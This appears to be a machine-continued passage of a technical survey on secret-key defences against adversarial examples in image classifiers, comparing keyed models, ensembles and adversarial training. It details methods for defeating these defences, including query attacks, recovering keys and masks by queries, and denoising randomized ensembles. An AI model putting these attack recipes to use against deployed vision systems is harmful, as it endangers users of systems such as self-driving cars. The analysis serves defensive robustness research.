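The tokens reduce accuracy on clean images very little and restore much of the accuracy lost to the attacks, especially in the larger models. They also help in segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. Pulfer and colleagues limited the PGD attacks to 8/255 and also required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels. The second requirement made the attacks milder by keeping the root-mean-square change below about 2.6 of the 255 steps, roughly a third of what the 8/255 limit alone would allow.

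In all of these tests, the attacker computed the adversarial examples without the tokens, and Pulfer and colleagues report no attack that uses them. They call the attacks white-box because the attacker has the public model's weights and the training data, but in the terms used for keyed models, this attacker is gray-box. In a 2024 poster on the same method, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy write that the tokens improve robustness "when kept secret".

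Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the missing one in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*. They also added learned tokens, which they call prompts, to a frozen public transformer. They trained the prompts and an output layer on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, and made the adversarial examples on the frozen model without the prompts, much as Pulfer and colleagues did. Accuracy was 93.21% on clean images, 87.62% under ten-step PGD that ignored the prompts, and 1.15% when PGD included them.

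Even without that last test, the results contained a known sign of misleading gradients. Single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 78.92%, a larger drop than ten steps of PGD caused.

Eskandar and colleagues then trained prompts against examples that took the prompts into account. With prompts only at the input, where Robustness Tokens also go, the best model had 44.72% clean accuracy and 15.24% under an informed PGD attack. They reached 38.27% under attack, with 79.05% on clean images, only after adding prompts to every layer and retraining the patch embedding. So a few tokens at the input seem to provide little robustness against an attacker who knows them. The experiments differ in the public model, the data and the training objective, so these results do not settle how robust Robustness Tokens would be, but it would be surprising if they kept most of their 50% or 60% accuracy under an attack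 that included the tokens.

### Learning the secret, or doing without it

The designs hide different things, and they also differ in how much work it takes to replace the secret after a leak.

| Design | What is secret | Work to replace it | How an attacker might learn it or avoid needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed copy of a finished model | key | reorder some weights | attack the plain model; compare the two sets of weights |
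| Several patch embeddings | keys, embeddings, output layers | one pass over ImageNet per key | obtain the weights, then train a substitute (untested) |
| Full fine-tuning | key and all fine-tuned weights | 15 hours on four A100 processors | take a device apart, then train a substitute (untested) |
| LoRA fine-tuning | key and the learned correction | 20 hours on one A100 | train a model under any other key |
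| Robustness Tokens | ten tokens | under 200 training steps | take a device apart; train other tokens (untested) |

The key to a finished model is the easiest secret to replace, but it doesn't protect against attacks made on the plain model. Robustness Tokens are nearly as easy to replace. However, the system uses them as they are, so someone with access to a device's memory can read them without having to decrypt or search for anything.

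Pulfer and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might train their own tokens. Since training is so quick, the attacker could train many sets and look for image changes that work against all of them. The designers point out that the owner can vary the number of tokens, their training settings and the layers where they enter, and leave how well an attacker can infer them to further research. But the attacker may not need the same tokens. Every set is trained to match the public model's features for the clean image, so two sets may well behave alike even if their values differ.

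Attacks made on a surrogate with a guessed key were almost useless against the frozen ConvMixer but defeated the LoRA models, although both designs leave most of the public weights unchanged. Sharing a public network therefore does not by itself ensure that attacks transfer from one secret to another. The direct test would be to train two sets of tokens, create adversarial images against the model with one set, and try them on the model with the other.

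More recent work attacks the public models themselves. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial examples that disrupt a model's features as much as possible without targeting a particular task, and measures their effect on several tasks and their transfer between models. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes attacks on the internal structure of transformers and reports damage to classification, captioning, image retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. These attacks do not need the owner's output layer, so keeping that layer secret, as the design with several patch embeddings does, is unlikely to add much protection. The secret has to change the features in a way that an attacker can't reproduce with the same public model and a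 few hundred training steps.

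## Attacks that only send queries, and ensembles of keyed models

An attacker without the weights, a surrogate model or the key may still be able to send images to the system and read its answers. If the provider applies the key to every incoming image, as in the self-driving car, those answers are enough for an attack because the system computes them with the correct key.

Suppose again that a network weights four pixels by (3, −1, 2, 1) after a secret shuffle that reverses their order. The attacker submits an image, raises its first pixel by 0.01 and submits it again. The score rises by 0.01, because the shuffle moves that pixel to last place, where the weight is 1. The same test on the other three pixels changes the score by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03. After five queries, the attacker has the true gradient with respect to the original image, (1, 2, −1, 3), without needing to know that the system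 shuffles the pixels.

Estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture by testing each value in turn would take 3,073 queries, so practical attacks use other methods. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the values at once in random directions and estimates the gradient from the changes in the output. NATTACK looks for a probability distribution around the image from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial. Like Square, both use the class probabilities the system returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label. It starts from a heavily altered image that the system already gets wrong, then reduces the change while keeping the answer wrong. None of these attacks sends a gradient back through the network, so gradient mismatch does not arise.

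### Single keyed models

AprilPyone and Kiya reported success rates under 7% for query attacks on FFX encryption with M = 16, but their attacker queried the model under a made-up key. These rates measure how well an attack on a wrongly keyed copy transfers to the real system, and do not apply when the provider scrambles the images itself.

Later the same year, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) acknowledged in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* that an attacker who sees the model's output can attack it without the key. They measured the success rates of three such attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

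| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | SPSA success (%) | NATTACK success (%) | Square success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.45 | 100.00 | 99.64 | 99.19 |
| Pixel shuffling, M = 4 | 91.84 | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| Whole-image permutation | 65.16 | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 |

PGD with a guessed key had succeeded in 3.30% of cases against a shuffled model that was probably this one, since it had the same clean accuracy. Almost all of that protection disappears once the attacker can query the real system. The attacks did not need an especially large number of queries either. Square had a limit of 2,000 queries per image, while the settings for SPSA and NATTACK imply about 25,000 to 50,000. An owner can limit queries, but that would hinder attacks on a plain model just as much.

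### Several channels with summed scores

Designers have tried to repair this weakness by combining several keyed networks. The earliest of these designs, by Taran and colleagues in 2019, had the broader purpose of recovering the accuracy that their single-permutation defence had lost and making the attacker fool several networks at once. They trained several networks, or channels, each on images scrambled with its own key. The system adds up the channels' scores and chooses the class with the highest total.

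With whole-image permutations, the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.03% for one channel to 41.47% for five and 39% for 25, compared with 21% for a plain network. Averaging over more channels cancels out mistakes that they make independently, but it cannot restore the local patterns that every permutation breaks up.

Taran and colleagues therefore moved the scrambling from the pixels to the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform. Flipping signs across the whole transform worked no better than permuting pixels. They then divided the coefficients into four equal bands, one for the coarse picture and three for vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. Each channel uses its key to flip signs in only one detail band, then transforms the result back into an image.

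If a key flips half the signs in its band, seven-eighths of all the coefficients remain unchanged. For a linear score equally sensitive to every coefficient, an attacker who ignores the flips still gets a gradient alignment of 0.75 with that channel.

The table gives error rates on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks are the three versions of CW, made on a plain network.

| Attack | Plain network (% error) | Permutations, 25 channels (% error) | Sign flips, 3 channels (% error) | Sign flips, 12 channels (% error) | Bands set to zero, 3 channels (% error) |
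|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 39 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 21.1 |
| CW, L2 | 100 | 39.04 | 22.42 | 20.79 | 23.28 |
| CW, L0 | 100 | 39.76 | 25.72 | 23.43 | 27.08 |
| CW, L-infinity | 100 | 39.21 | 22.8 | 20.81 | 23.27 |

With 12 channels, the system makes fewer errors on clean images than the plain network, and the attacks raise its error rate by at most five points. This solves the accuracy problem but requires training 12 networks. The last column, however, casts doubt on how much the key contributes. It shows a version in which each channel sets the coefficients of its band to zero. Taran and colleagues note that a key could choose the bands, but they were fixed in this experiment, so the system had no secret. Its error rates under attack were still within about 1.4 points of those for sign flips with the same number of channels.

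*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), which extends this design, provides the missing baseline. In its tests, CW examples made on one plain network caused few errors in another plain network with the same architecture but different initial random weights. The low error rates in the 2019 table may therefore be due more to CW's poor transfer between networks than to the defence.

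### Key-based diversified aggregation

The 2019 paper left attacks that don't use gradients to future work. The extended design, key-based diversified aggregation, was tested against a query attack run on the real system. The attack, OnePixel, uses an evolutionary search to choose one, three or five pixels to alter. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate of a plain VGG16 to about 60–80% and that of a plain ResNet-18 to about 35–60%. The multi-channel system's error rate stayed close to its rate on clean images.

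Unlike the attacker in the FFX test, this one received answers computed with the right keys. But the extended design also has a filter in front of the channels. When a pixel differs greatly from the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, the filter replaces it with the local mean. This attack strongly alters a handful of pixels, which such a filter removes, so the filter might stop it without any keys. The tests did not include SPSA or Square, which make small changes to many pixels and would more easily escape the filter.

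The design can also use another key to select which channels count towards the result. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* argues that the attacker then faces a huge number of possible combinations and cannot fool all the classifiers with a single change to the image. It offers no proof, and later experiments with keyed transformers contradict the claim about a single change.

### A vote behind a front-end model

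AprilPyone and Kiya designed their ensemble specifically to resist query attacks. It has nine ResNet-18 networks, each trained with its own shuffling key. One of them, the front-end model, supplies the class probabilities that users see, but all nine vote on the final label. In the preferred version, the front-end model uses M = 16 and the other eight use M = 2. Clean accuracy was 95.56%, slightly above that of a single plain network.

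SPSA, NATTACK and Square all use output probabilities, which in this system come from the front-end model, so the attacker sees the scores of one of the nine voting models. In the table, only the front-end model's block size changes, and the other eight models always use M = 2.

| Front-end block size | Clean accuracy (%) | SPSA success (%) | NATTACK success (%) | Square success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
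| 16 | 95.56 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 95.31 | 17.39 | 1.46 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 95.30 | 30.95 | 6.45 | 7.12 |
| 2 | 95.38 | 58.33 | 9.21 | 11.32 |

SPSA's success rate rises steadily as the front-end model becomes more like the other voters, and the other two attacks show roughly the same trend. We would expect this if the attacker is attacking only the front-end model and misleads the other eight only when the attack transfers. The preferred version resists the attacks best because its probabilities come from the model that least resembles the rest. The low success rates therefore show that attacks transfer badly from a model unlike the other voters, but they don't establish how hard it is to change the vote.

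The system returns the winning label, so an attacker can see the result of each vote. The Boundary Attack needs only this label and was already available, but AprilPyone and Kiya did not test it or any other attack that uses labels alone. They also did not test adversarial examples made on a plain network, although eight of the nine voters use shuffling with M = 2, which changes an image very little.

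In a later, more pessimistic assessment, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024), Iijima, Shiota and Kiya state that earlier ensembles of keyed models are not robust to black-box attacks aimed at the ensemble itself.

### A random subset for every query

Their remedy is to make the outputs unpredictable. Iijima and colleagues introduced the method in their 2023 test of four keyed vision transformers (M = 16). For each image, the system picks three or four of the transformers at random and averages their outputs, so the same image can get different probabilities each time. Their longer 2024 paper adds tests with five transformers and on ImageNet. The limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, whose images are again enlarged, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

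| Data | System | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain transformer | 99.03 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four keyed, fixed average | 98.27 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four keyed, random subset | 98.20 | 76.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five keyed, fixed average | 98.29 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five keyed, random subset | 98.23 | 80.08 |
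| ImageNet | Four keyed, fixed average | 79.82 | 7.37 |
| ImageNet | Four keyed, random subset | 79.75 | 67.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement from using several keyed models comes from choosing among them at random. Adding more keys barely helps on its own. A fixed average of four or five keyed transformers is almost as easy to defeat as a single one, because every answer reflects all the members, so the attack works on them together.

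Random answers make Square unreliable because it compares each trial with the best result so far. Suppose a change lowers the correct class's probability by 0.01, while a new subset moves that probability up or down by 0.05. Most comparisons then depend on chance. Square also keeps a reading that was low by chance as its best result, and later changes that are real improvements fail to beat it.

The obvious countermeasure is to submit each trial several times and average the answers, much as EOT does for gradient attacks. None of the three papers on random ensembles reports testing this. If the ensemble has four members, an attacker who sees exact probabilities can recover the fixed ensemble's exact output instead of estimating it. There are only five possible subsets, one with all four members and four with three, so each image has at most five different outputs. Seeing all five would take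 about 11 to 17 queries on average, depending on how the system draws the subset. The attacker can then identify the fixed ensemble's output because it equals the mean of the other four.

The attacker could then run Square on the outputs of the fixed ensemble, where it reduced accuracy to 1.54%. At AutoAttack's usual 5,000 trials, this would take roughly 57,000 to 83,000 queries per image. None of the three papers tests this attack, and the resulting image would still have to fool whichever subset is used next, so the attacker might have to push the change somewhat further. Returning only labels would make the attack harder. Still, the 76.50% figure measures how Square performs on noisy outputs when it doesn't account for the noise, not the system's robust accuracy.

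It is also unclear whether the random ensemble needs keys to resist Square. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) cites earlier work in which a little random noise, with no key, impeded all the label-only attacks then available. Iijima and colleagues did not include a random ensemble of four plain transformers, which would have shown how much of the 76.50% comes from randomness alone.

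The keys do matter against AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, which had no effect on the random ensemble when the attacker had no keys. Accuracy was 98.22% under APGD-ce and 98.20% on clean images. Square therefore accounts for almost all of the drop to 76.29% under the combined AutoAttack.

Iijima and colleagues also measured APGD-ce's success rate when keys leak. It was 2.73% with one of the four keys, 71.74% with two and 99.90% with all four. An attacker with all the keys can attack the members jointly and find a single change to the image that fools almost any subset of them. Random selection therefore offers almost no protection against this attacker, and the transformers have no robustness of their own.

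The papers report no joint attack made without the real keys. An attacker could fine-tune several transformers under made-up keys, find changes that fool all of them, and submit the changed images to the ensemble. The attacker could also use an adversarially trained public model as the source, since such a model worked well against a single shuffled network. In the reported tests, attacks were always made on the ensemble itself, so the results give little evidence about attacks made on other models.

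### Recovering the preprocessing by queries

Query attacks on these systems treat any processing before the network as unknown. Sitawarin and colleagues asked whether an attacker would gain by identifying that processing. They studied steps that most image systems perform, such as cropping and resizing, and assumed that the attacker sees only labels.

The table shows results for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, on an ImageNet ResNet-18. Each number is the average L2 length of the change needed to alter the label, so a smaller number means a stronger attack.

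| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

These steps hinder an attacker who doesn't know about them because they discard information. Nearest-pixel resizing from 1,024 to 224 keeps only about one pixel in 21, so most of the attacker's changes never reach the network. An attacker who knows the step can attack an image at the network's input size, then compute the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the same result. Extra queries do not make up for not knowing the step. In one comparison, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attacks never caught up with the informed ones.

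To identify an unknown step, Sitawarin and colleagues first look for two images that get different labels but differ in only one pixel, by 1/255 of the intensity range. Finding such a pair takes about 40 queries. Because the pair lies at the decision boundary, almost any further change that reaches the network is likely to alter one of the labels.

The attacker now guesses a step, such as a crop to 224 pixels, and alters both images only in places that this crop would discard. If the guess is right, the network receives the same input, so the labels cannot change. If it is wrong, some of the changes probably reach the network and flip a label. Repeating the test makes a false conclusion unlikely.

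On public ImageNet models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying the preprocessing took an average of 52 queries for a central crop of unknown size and 70 for the JPEG quality setting. Finding the resize setting took 632 queries when it could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only about 49 when the attacker considered just the common settings. The attacker needs to make these queries only once and can use the result for every later image.

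The method does not carry over to the main keyed transformations. Pixel shuffling, bit flipping and FFX encryption all turn different images into different inputs, so even a correct guess would not predict a change to the image that the transformation removes. The method also checks candidates from a list, which is practical for a few hundred image sizes but not for the 10⁶¹ possible shuffles with M = 4. Binary search can find a crop easily, because a guess that is too large leaves the labels unchanged and one that is too small tends to change them, but shuffles have no such ordering to search.

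Keyed transformations that discard information are more vulnerable. If the key keeps a secret selection of pixel values, as in one of Taran and colleagues' variants, the attacker could take a pair of images at the decision boundary and change one value at a time. Values that never affect either image's label are probably among those the key discards. This might take thousands of queries for a CIFAR-10 image, but the query count would grow with the number of pixel values, not with the number of possible selections. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test keyed transformations, so this remains a conjecture.

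An attacker has little reason to use queries to recover a shuffling key. Shuffling passes every change to the image on to the model at full size, whereas cropping and resizing waste queries because they remove or weaken changes. The Square attack therefore did about as well against AprilPyone and Kiya's shuffled model as against their plain one, with the same number of queries.

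## Secrecy compared with robust training

Query attacks defeat a keyed model because its decision boundary still runs close to most images. Small changes to an image can therefore still make the model's answer wrong, and the owner relies on attackers not finding them. Adversarial training aims to reduce how many changes within the size limit affect the answer, by training the network on images that an attack has already altered.

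Suppose a classifier gives four pixels the weights (3, −1, 2, 1) and classifies an image correctly whenever its score is positive. If the pixel values, measured from mid-grey, are (0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02), the score is 0.14. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.03 and knows which weight belongs to which pixel can lower the score by 7ε = 0.21, making it negative. If a secret shuffle hides the order, the attack fails for 18 of the 24 keys the attacker might guess, but a change that makes the score negative still exists. A classifier with the weights (3, 0, 0, 0) gives the same image a score of 0.12, and no permitted change can lower that by more than 0.09, so the score stays positive without a secret key. However, this classifier ignores three of the four pixels, so it will misjudge some images that the other gets right.

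### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most (the maximum), and the owner chooses the weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average (the minimum). Carlini and colleagues give the bracketed quantity, averaged over images, as a common definition of a finished model's robustness, so the owner's training directly optimizes the quantity used to test the model.

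Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the owner approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training images, the owner runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images. For a linear score, the worst change always lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the owner seeks weights that give a high score after this deduction.

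Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per batch takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. AprilPyone and Kiya describe two shortcuts. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass, and "fast" adversarial training replaces PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. The trained network takes no more computation to run than a plain one.

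### Results on the public leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. The attacker has the complete model, and the rules are meant to keep out defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of the leaderboard's 186 models with that of plain networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the category's average loss of clean accuracy.

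| Data and limit | Clean accuracy of the leader (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Average clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 8.52 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The losses are approximate because Bunzel found an exact match in design for only about half of the models. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

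The leading models are large networks, while most keyed models in the designers' tests were ResNet-18s. For a close relative of ResNet-18, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a 2020 method with 81.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.09% under AutoAttack, and a 2023 method with 81.90% and 49.40%. At this size, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points, while pixel shuffling with M = 4 lowered it by fewer than four in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests.

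### Equal knowledge for both attackers

An attack test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but for adversarially trained models the limit is probably close to the true value. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 with a 2025 method kept 62.29% accuracy under single-step FGSM and 49.10% under AutoAttack, with results for several other attacks in between. The accuracy of Rusu and colleagues' shuffled model ranged from 60.65% to zero, depending on which models the attacker could use to compute the changes to the images. This wide range means the higher figures mostly measured the attacker's resources.

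A fair comparison of the two models assumes attackers with the same knowledge. Against an attacker who knows everything, the leading CIFAR-10 model keeps about 75% accuracy and the shuffled model keeps none. Against attackers without the target's weights, the shuffled model's accuracy was 21.17% under the best transfer attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the reverse. The leading model should therefore keep at least roughly 75% accuracy under transfer attacks too.

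Keyed models do perform better against an attacker who can only guess a key. In AprilPyone and Kiya's comparison, the model with fast adversarial training had only 83.80% accuracy on clean images, so it would have ranked below FFX encryption even against an equally helpless attacker. Its lower rank would have been due to its errors on clean images, though, and the leading model has since reduced that error rate to 6.4%.

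Some owners worry about accidents as much as about attackers, and secrecy does not prevent accidents. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. If a determined attacker with full knowledge of the model finds no fault, that is strong evidence that chance will not produce one either. An attacker's failure to fool a keyed model without the key is not such evidence, because a smear on the lens that happens to push an image across the decision boundary causes an error whether or not anyone knows the key.

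Adversarial training targets one kind and size of change, so a network trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255 may do much worse under larger changes or a different norm. A defense based on a secret key doesn't depend on the norm in this way.

### Computational hardness as protection

Taran and colleagues defend secrecy by analogy with cryptography. They argue that no algorithm is secure without a secret, so defences against attackers who know everything will rarely be practical. Cryptography supports part of this argument. Someone with unlimited computing power could break any cipher that protects long messages with a short key, but such ciphers are useful because nobody has that much power.

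In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved that a classifier can have the same kind of protection for a task they constructed using digital signatures. Adversarial examples exist for this classifier, but no feasible computation finds them. A digital signature is a short code computed from a message with a private signing key. Anyone with the matching verification key can check the code, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid code for a new message.

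The construction starts from any classifier h that is vulnerable to small changes:

1. For each image x, the source of the images draws a fresh pair of keys and signs x.
2. The source writes the verification key in an error-correcting code, which repeats the information so thoroughly that an attacker must alter many bits to turn one key into another.
3. The source sends the image, the signature and the encoded verification key together as one input.
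4. The classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it answers h(x), and otherwise it rejects the input.

The attacker may change a limited number of positions in this input (a limit on Hamming distance). Changing only the signature does not help, because h(x) stays the same. Changing the image requires a new valid signature, which the attacker cannot feasibly compute. The attacker could sign the changed image after replacing the verification key with their own, but replacing the key takes more changes than the limit allows.

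Garg and colleagues prove that if h has an error rate of α on unaltered images, any attacker with realistic computing power succeeds with a probability of at most α plus a negligible amount. Realistic here means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An attacker with unlimited computing power can alter the image, try every signature until one is valid, and succeed at least as often as against h alone. The proof assumes that secure short signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe.

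A self-driving car cannot simply reject a traffic sign, so Garg and colleagues also construct a two-class task in which the classifier always answers. Its error rate is almost zero against realistic attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a classifier can be safer against realistic attackers than against unlimited ones only if some problems are hard to solve in typical cases. Nobody has yet proved that such problems exist, so a proof of this kind of protection has to start from an unproven assumption, as most proofs in cryptography do.

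### Why the proof does not cover shuffled photographs

The signed classifier contains no secret. An attacker who reads all its weights still has to forge a signature, because whoever produced the image keeps the secret signing key. With a keyed classifier, the model under attack contains the secret, and its owner trained the weights to work with it.

Ordinary photographs also come without signatures. A camera could add them, but a signature only shows that nobody altered the file after the camera signed it. If an attacker puts a sticker on a traffic sign, the camera will still sign the photograph. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can have this kind of protection.

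Their proof also depends on the fact that fooling the signed classifier requires forging a signature, which makes the attack at least as hard as forgery. No comparable argument shows that attacking a pixel-shuffled model requires solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The huge number of possible shuffles does not make up for this, because the linear substitute in the bypass attack grows far more slowly than the number of keys.

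A moderate increase in the attacker's work doesn't count as protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives the example of two defences that are equally robust even though attacking one takes one second per image and attacking the other takes ten. In cryptography, a longer key can make an attack infeasible, but there is no evidence that a longer shuffling key does this.

### The conditions a secret must meet

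AprilPyone and Kiya cite Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret: it must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by queries. They consider their key acceptable because the owner can replace it by retraining. In their experiments, retraining took 200 passes over the training data for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet, where they started from an already trained network. If every car in a fleet of 100,000 has its own key, the manufacturer must train 100,000 networks. If one car's key leaks, only that car's network needs retraining, whereas a leaked shared key would require a new network for the whole fleet.

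Replacing the key also helps only against attacks that used the old key. Adversarial examples made on a plain or adversarially trained surrogate don't depend on the key, so they should work about as well on the new model as on the old one.

The key is exposed to anyone who can see the scrambled image, as Taran and colleagues acknowledge. For the block-wise methods, one image is enough. Against shuffling with M = 4, the attacker submits an image containing a block of 48 different values and sees where each one moved. Against bit flipping, the attacker can submit a black image, because every flipped position turns white. On a phone or in a car, the scrambled image has to be in memory when the network receives it.

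AprilPyone and Kiya's case for the condition about queries is weaker, because they assume that the attacker never sees an output computed with the right key, which excludes the attacker the condition describes.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, tested this condition on another defence that relies on a secret transformation. AI-Guardian uses a public network with three secrets. A mask discards some pixels of every image, a pattern fills the gaps, and the network has learned to answer such images according to a secret reordering of the classes, which the owner then reverses. The attacker has the public network and can query the complete system for its scores. Carlini recovered the secrets one after another:

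- **The mask.** He submitted a black image, then images that each had a single bright pixel. If the scores stayed the same, the mask had discarded that pixel. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, this takes 785 queries.
- **The reordering.** On the public network, it is much easier to push an image from its true class to that class's secret partner than to any other class. Ten steps of PGD for each pair of classes were enough to identify the partners, without any queries.
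- **The pattern.** He adjusted a trial pattern by gradient descent until the public network gave the same scores as the complete system. This needs the scores for about 78 images, and those from the search for the mask will do.

Carlini tested each step on 100 models and recovered the secret perfectly every time. With all three secrets, his attack reduced the accuracy of the designers' MNIST model to 0% under an L-infinity limit of 0.25. The designers had not tried to extract the secrets, and they acknowledge that the attack succeeds. The attack also took little effort to develop, since GPT-4 wrote all the code from Carlini's instructions.

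A shuffle discards nothing, so an attacker has no mask to search for but could still search for the pattern. With the shuffled model's weights, the attacker could train a linear layer in front of the network until the two together gave the same scores as the real system. Rusu and colleagues' bypass attack is similar but uses labelled images instead of queries, and it left the shuffled model with no robust accuracy.

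That attack also shows that the two conditions are not sufficient. Even if a key is quick to replace and impossible to extract, the defence fails if attackers do not need it. Encryption has to meet a stricter standard, under which nobody without the key can feasibly learn the message by any means.

### What a leak costs

An adversarially trained model has no key that could leak. If a shuffled model's key leaks, the model loses its protection for every image at once. Tanaka and colleagues' test with the correct key showed that the model is then as easy to fool as a plain one.

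A rough calculation shows how reliable the secret would have to be. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, MaungMaung and colleagues' fully fine-tuned transformer with M = 4 kept 78.76% accuracy against attacks made on the public model, compared with 62.12% for the leading adversarially trained model. Let p be the probability that an attacker has the key, or some other attack that works as well, and suppose that accuracy then falls to zero. The keyed model has the higher expected accuracy if

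(1 − p) × 78.76 > 62.12

which means that p must be below about 21%. An owner who controls the hardware and expects only casual attackers might accept that. But p also has to cover attacks that nobody has yet tried on this model, such as the bypass attack, and an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again.

### Adversarial training with a key

In 2019, AprilPyone and colleagues tested secret-key encryption combined with robust training on CIFAR-10, using the earlier encryption scheme that splits each eight-bit value into two halves. For both training and testing, they ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.1, about three times the usual limit.

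| Training | Error on clean test images | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 0.137 | 1.000 |
| Encrypted, one key | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| Encrypted, one key, adversarial training | 0.830 | 0.040 |
| Encrypted, changing keys | 0.506 | 0.792 |
| Encrypted, changing keys, adversarial training | 0.617 | 0.690 |

With one key, adversarial training lowered the error under attack to 0.040 but raised the clean error to 0.830. AprilPyone and colleagues explain that the network had become biased towards adversarial examples, and conclude that standard adversarial training does not suit encrypted images.

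The 0.040 cannot be a worst-case error rate, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged and the network misclassifies 83% of unchanged images. The network also did better on attacked images than the plain network did on clean ones, so the added noise must have helped it. PGD uses the true class to compute the noise, and the network probably learned to recognise the class from the noise instead of the picture. Clean images lack this noise, which would explain why accuracy on them fell to 17%, not far above guessing.

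Noise can help in this way only if PGD fails to fool the network during training, and the encryption scheme may cause that failure. When a pixel value rises from 127 to 128, its upper four bits change from 7 to 8 and its lower four from 15 to 0. Small changes thus become large and irregular, and gradients predict their effect poorly. The owner then never trains on the worst-case inputs that the min-max objective requires.

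AI-Guardian also includes a round of adversarial training on examples made with a previous version of the network, whereas the min-max procedure always attacks the current weights. AI-Guardian's adversarial training gave no measurable protection once Carlini knew the secrets.

Neither result rules out the combination for pixel shuffling. A shuffle P_K maps the set of permitted changes onto itself, so the worst case is the same before and after shuffling:

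max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, P_K(x + δ), y) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, P_K x + δ, y)

The owner can therefore run ordinary adversarial training on shuffled images, with correct gradients. If the key leaked, the model would keep whatever robustness this training had given it. The shuffle and the adversarial training would probably each reduce clean accuracy. The key might also add little protection while it stayed secret, because public adversarially trained models were already the best surrogates for attacking an ordinary shuffled network, and they may resemble a shuffled network that was adversarially trained even more closely.
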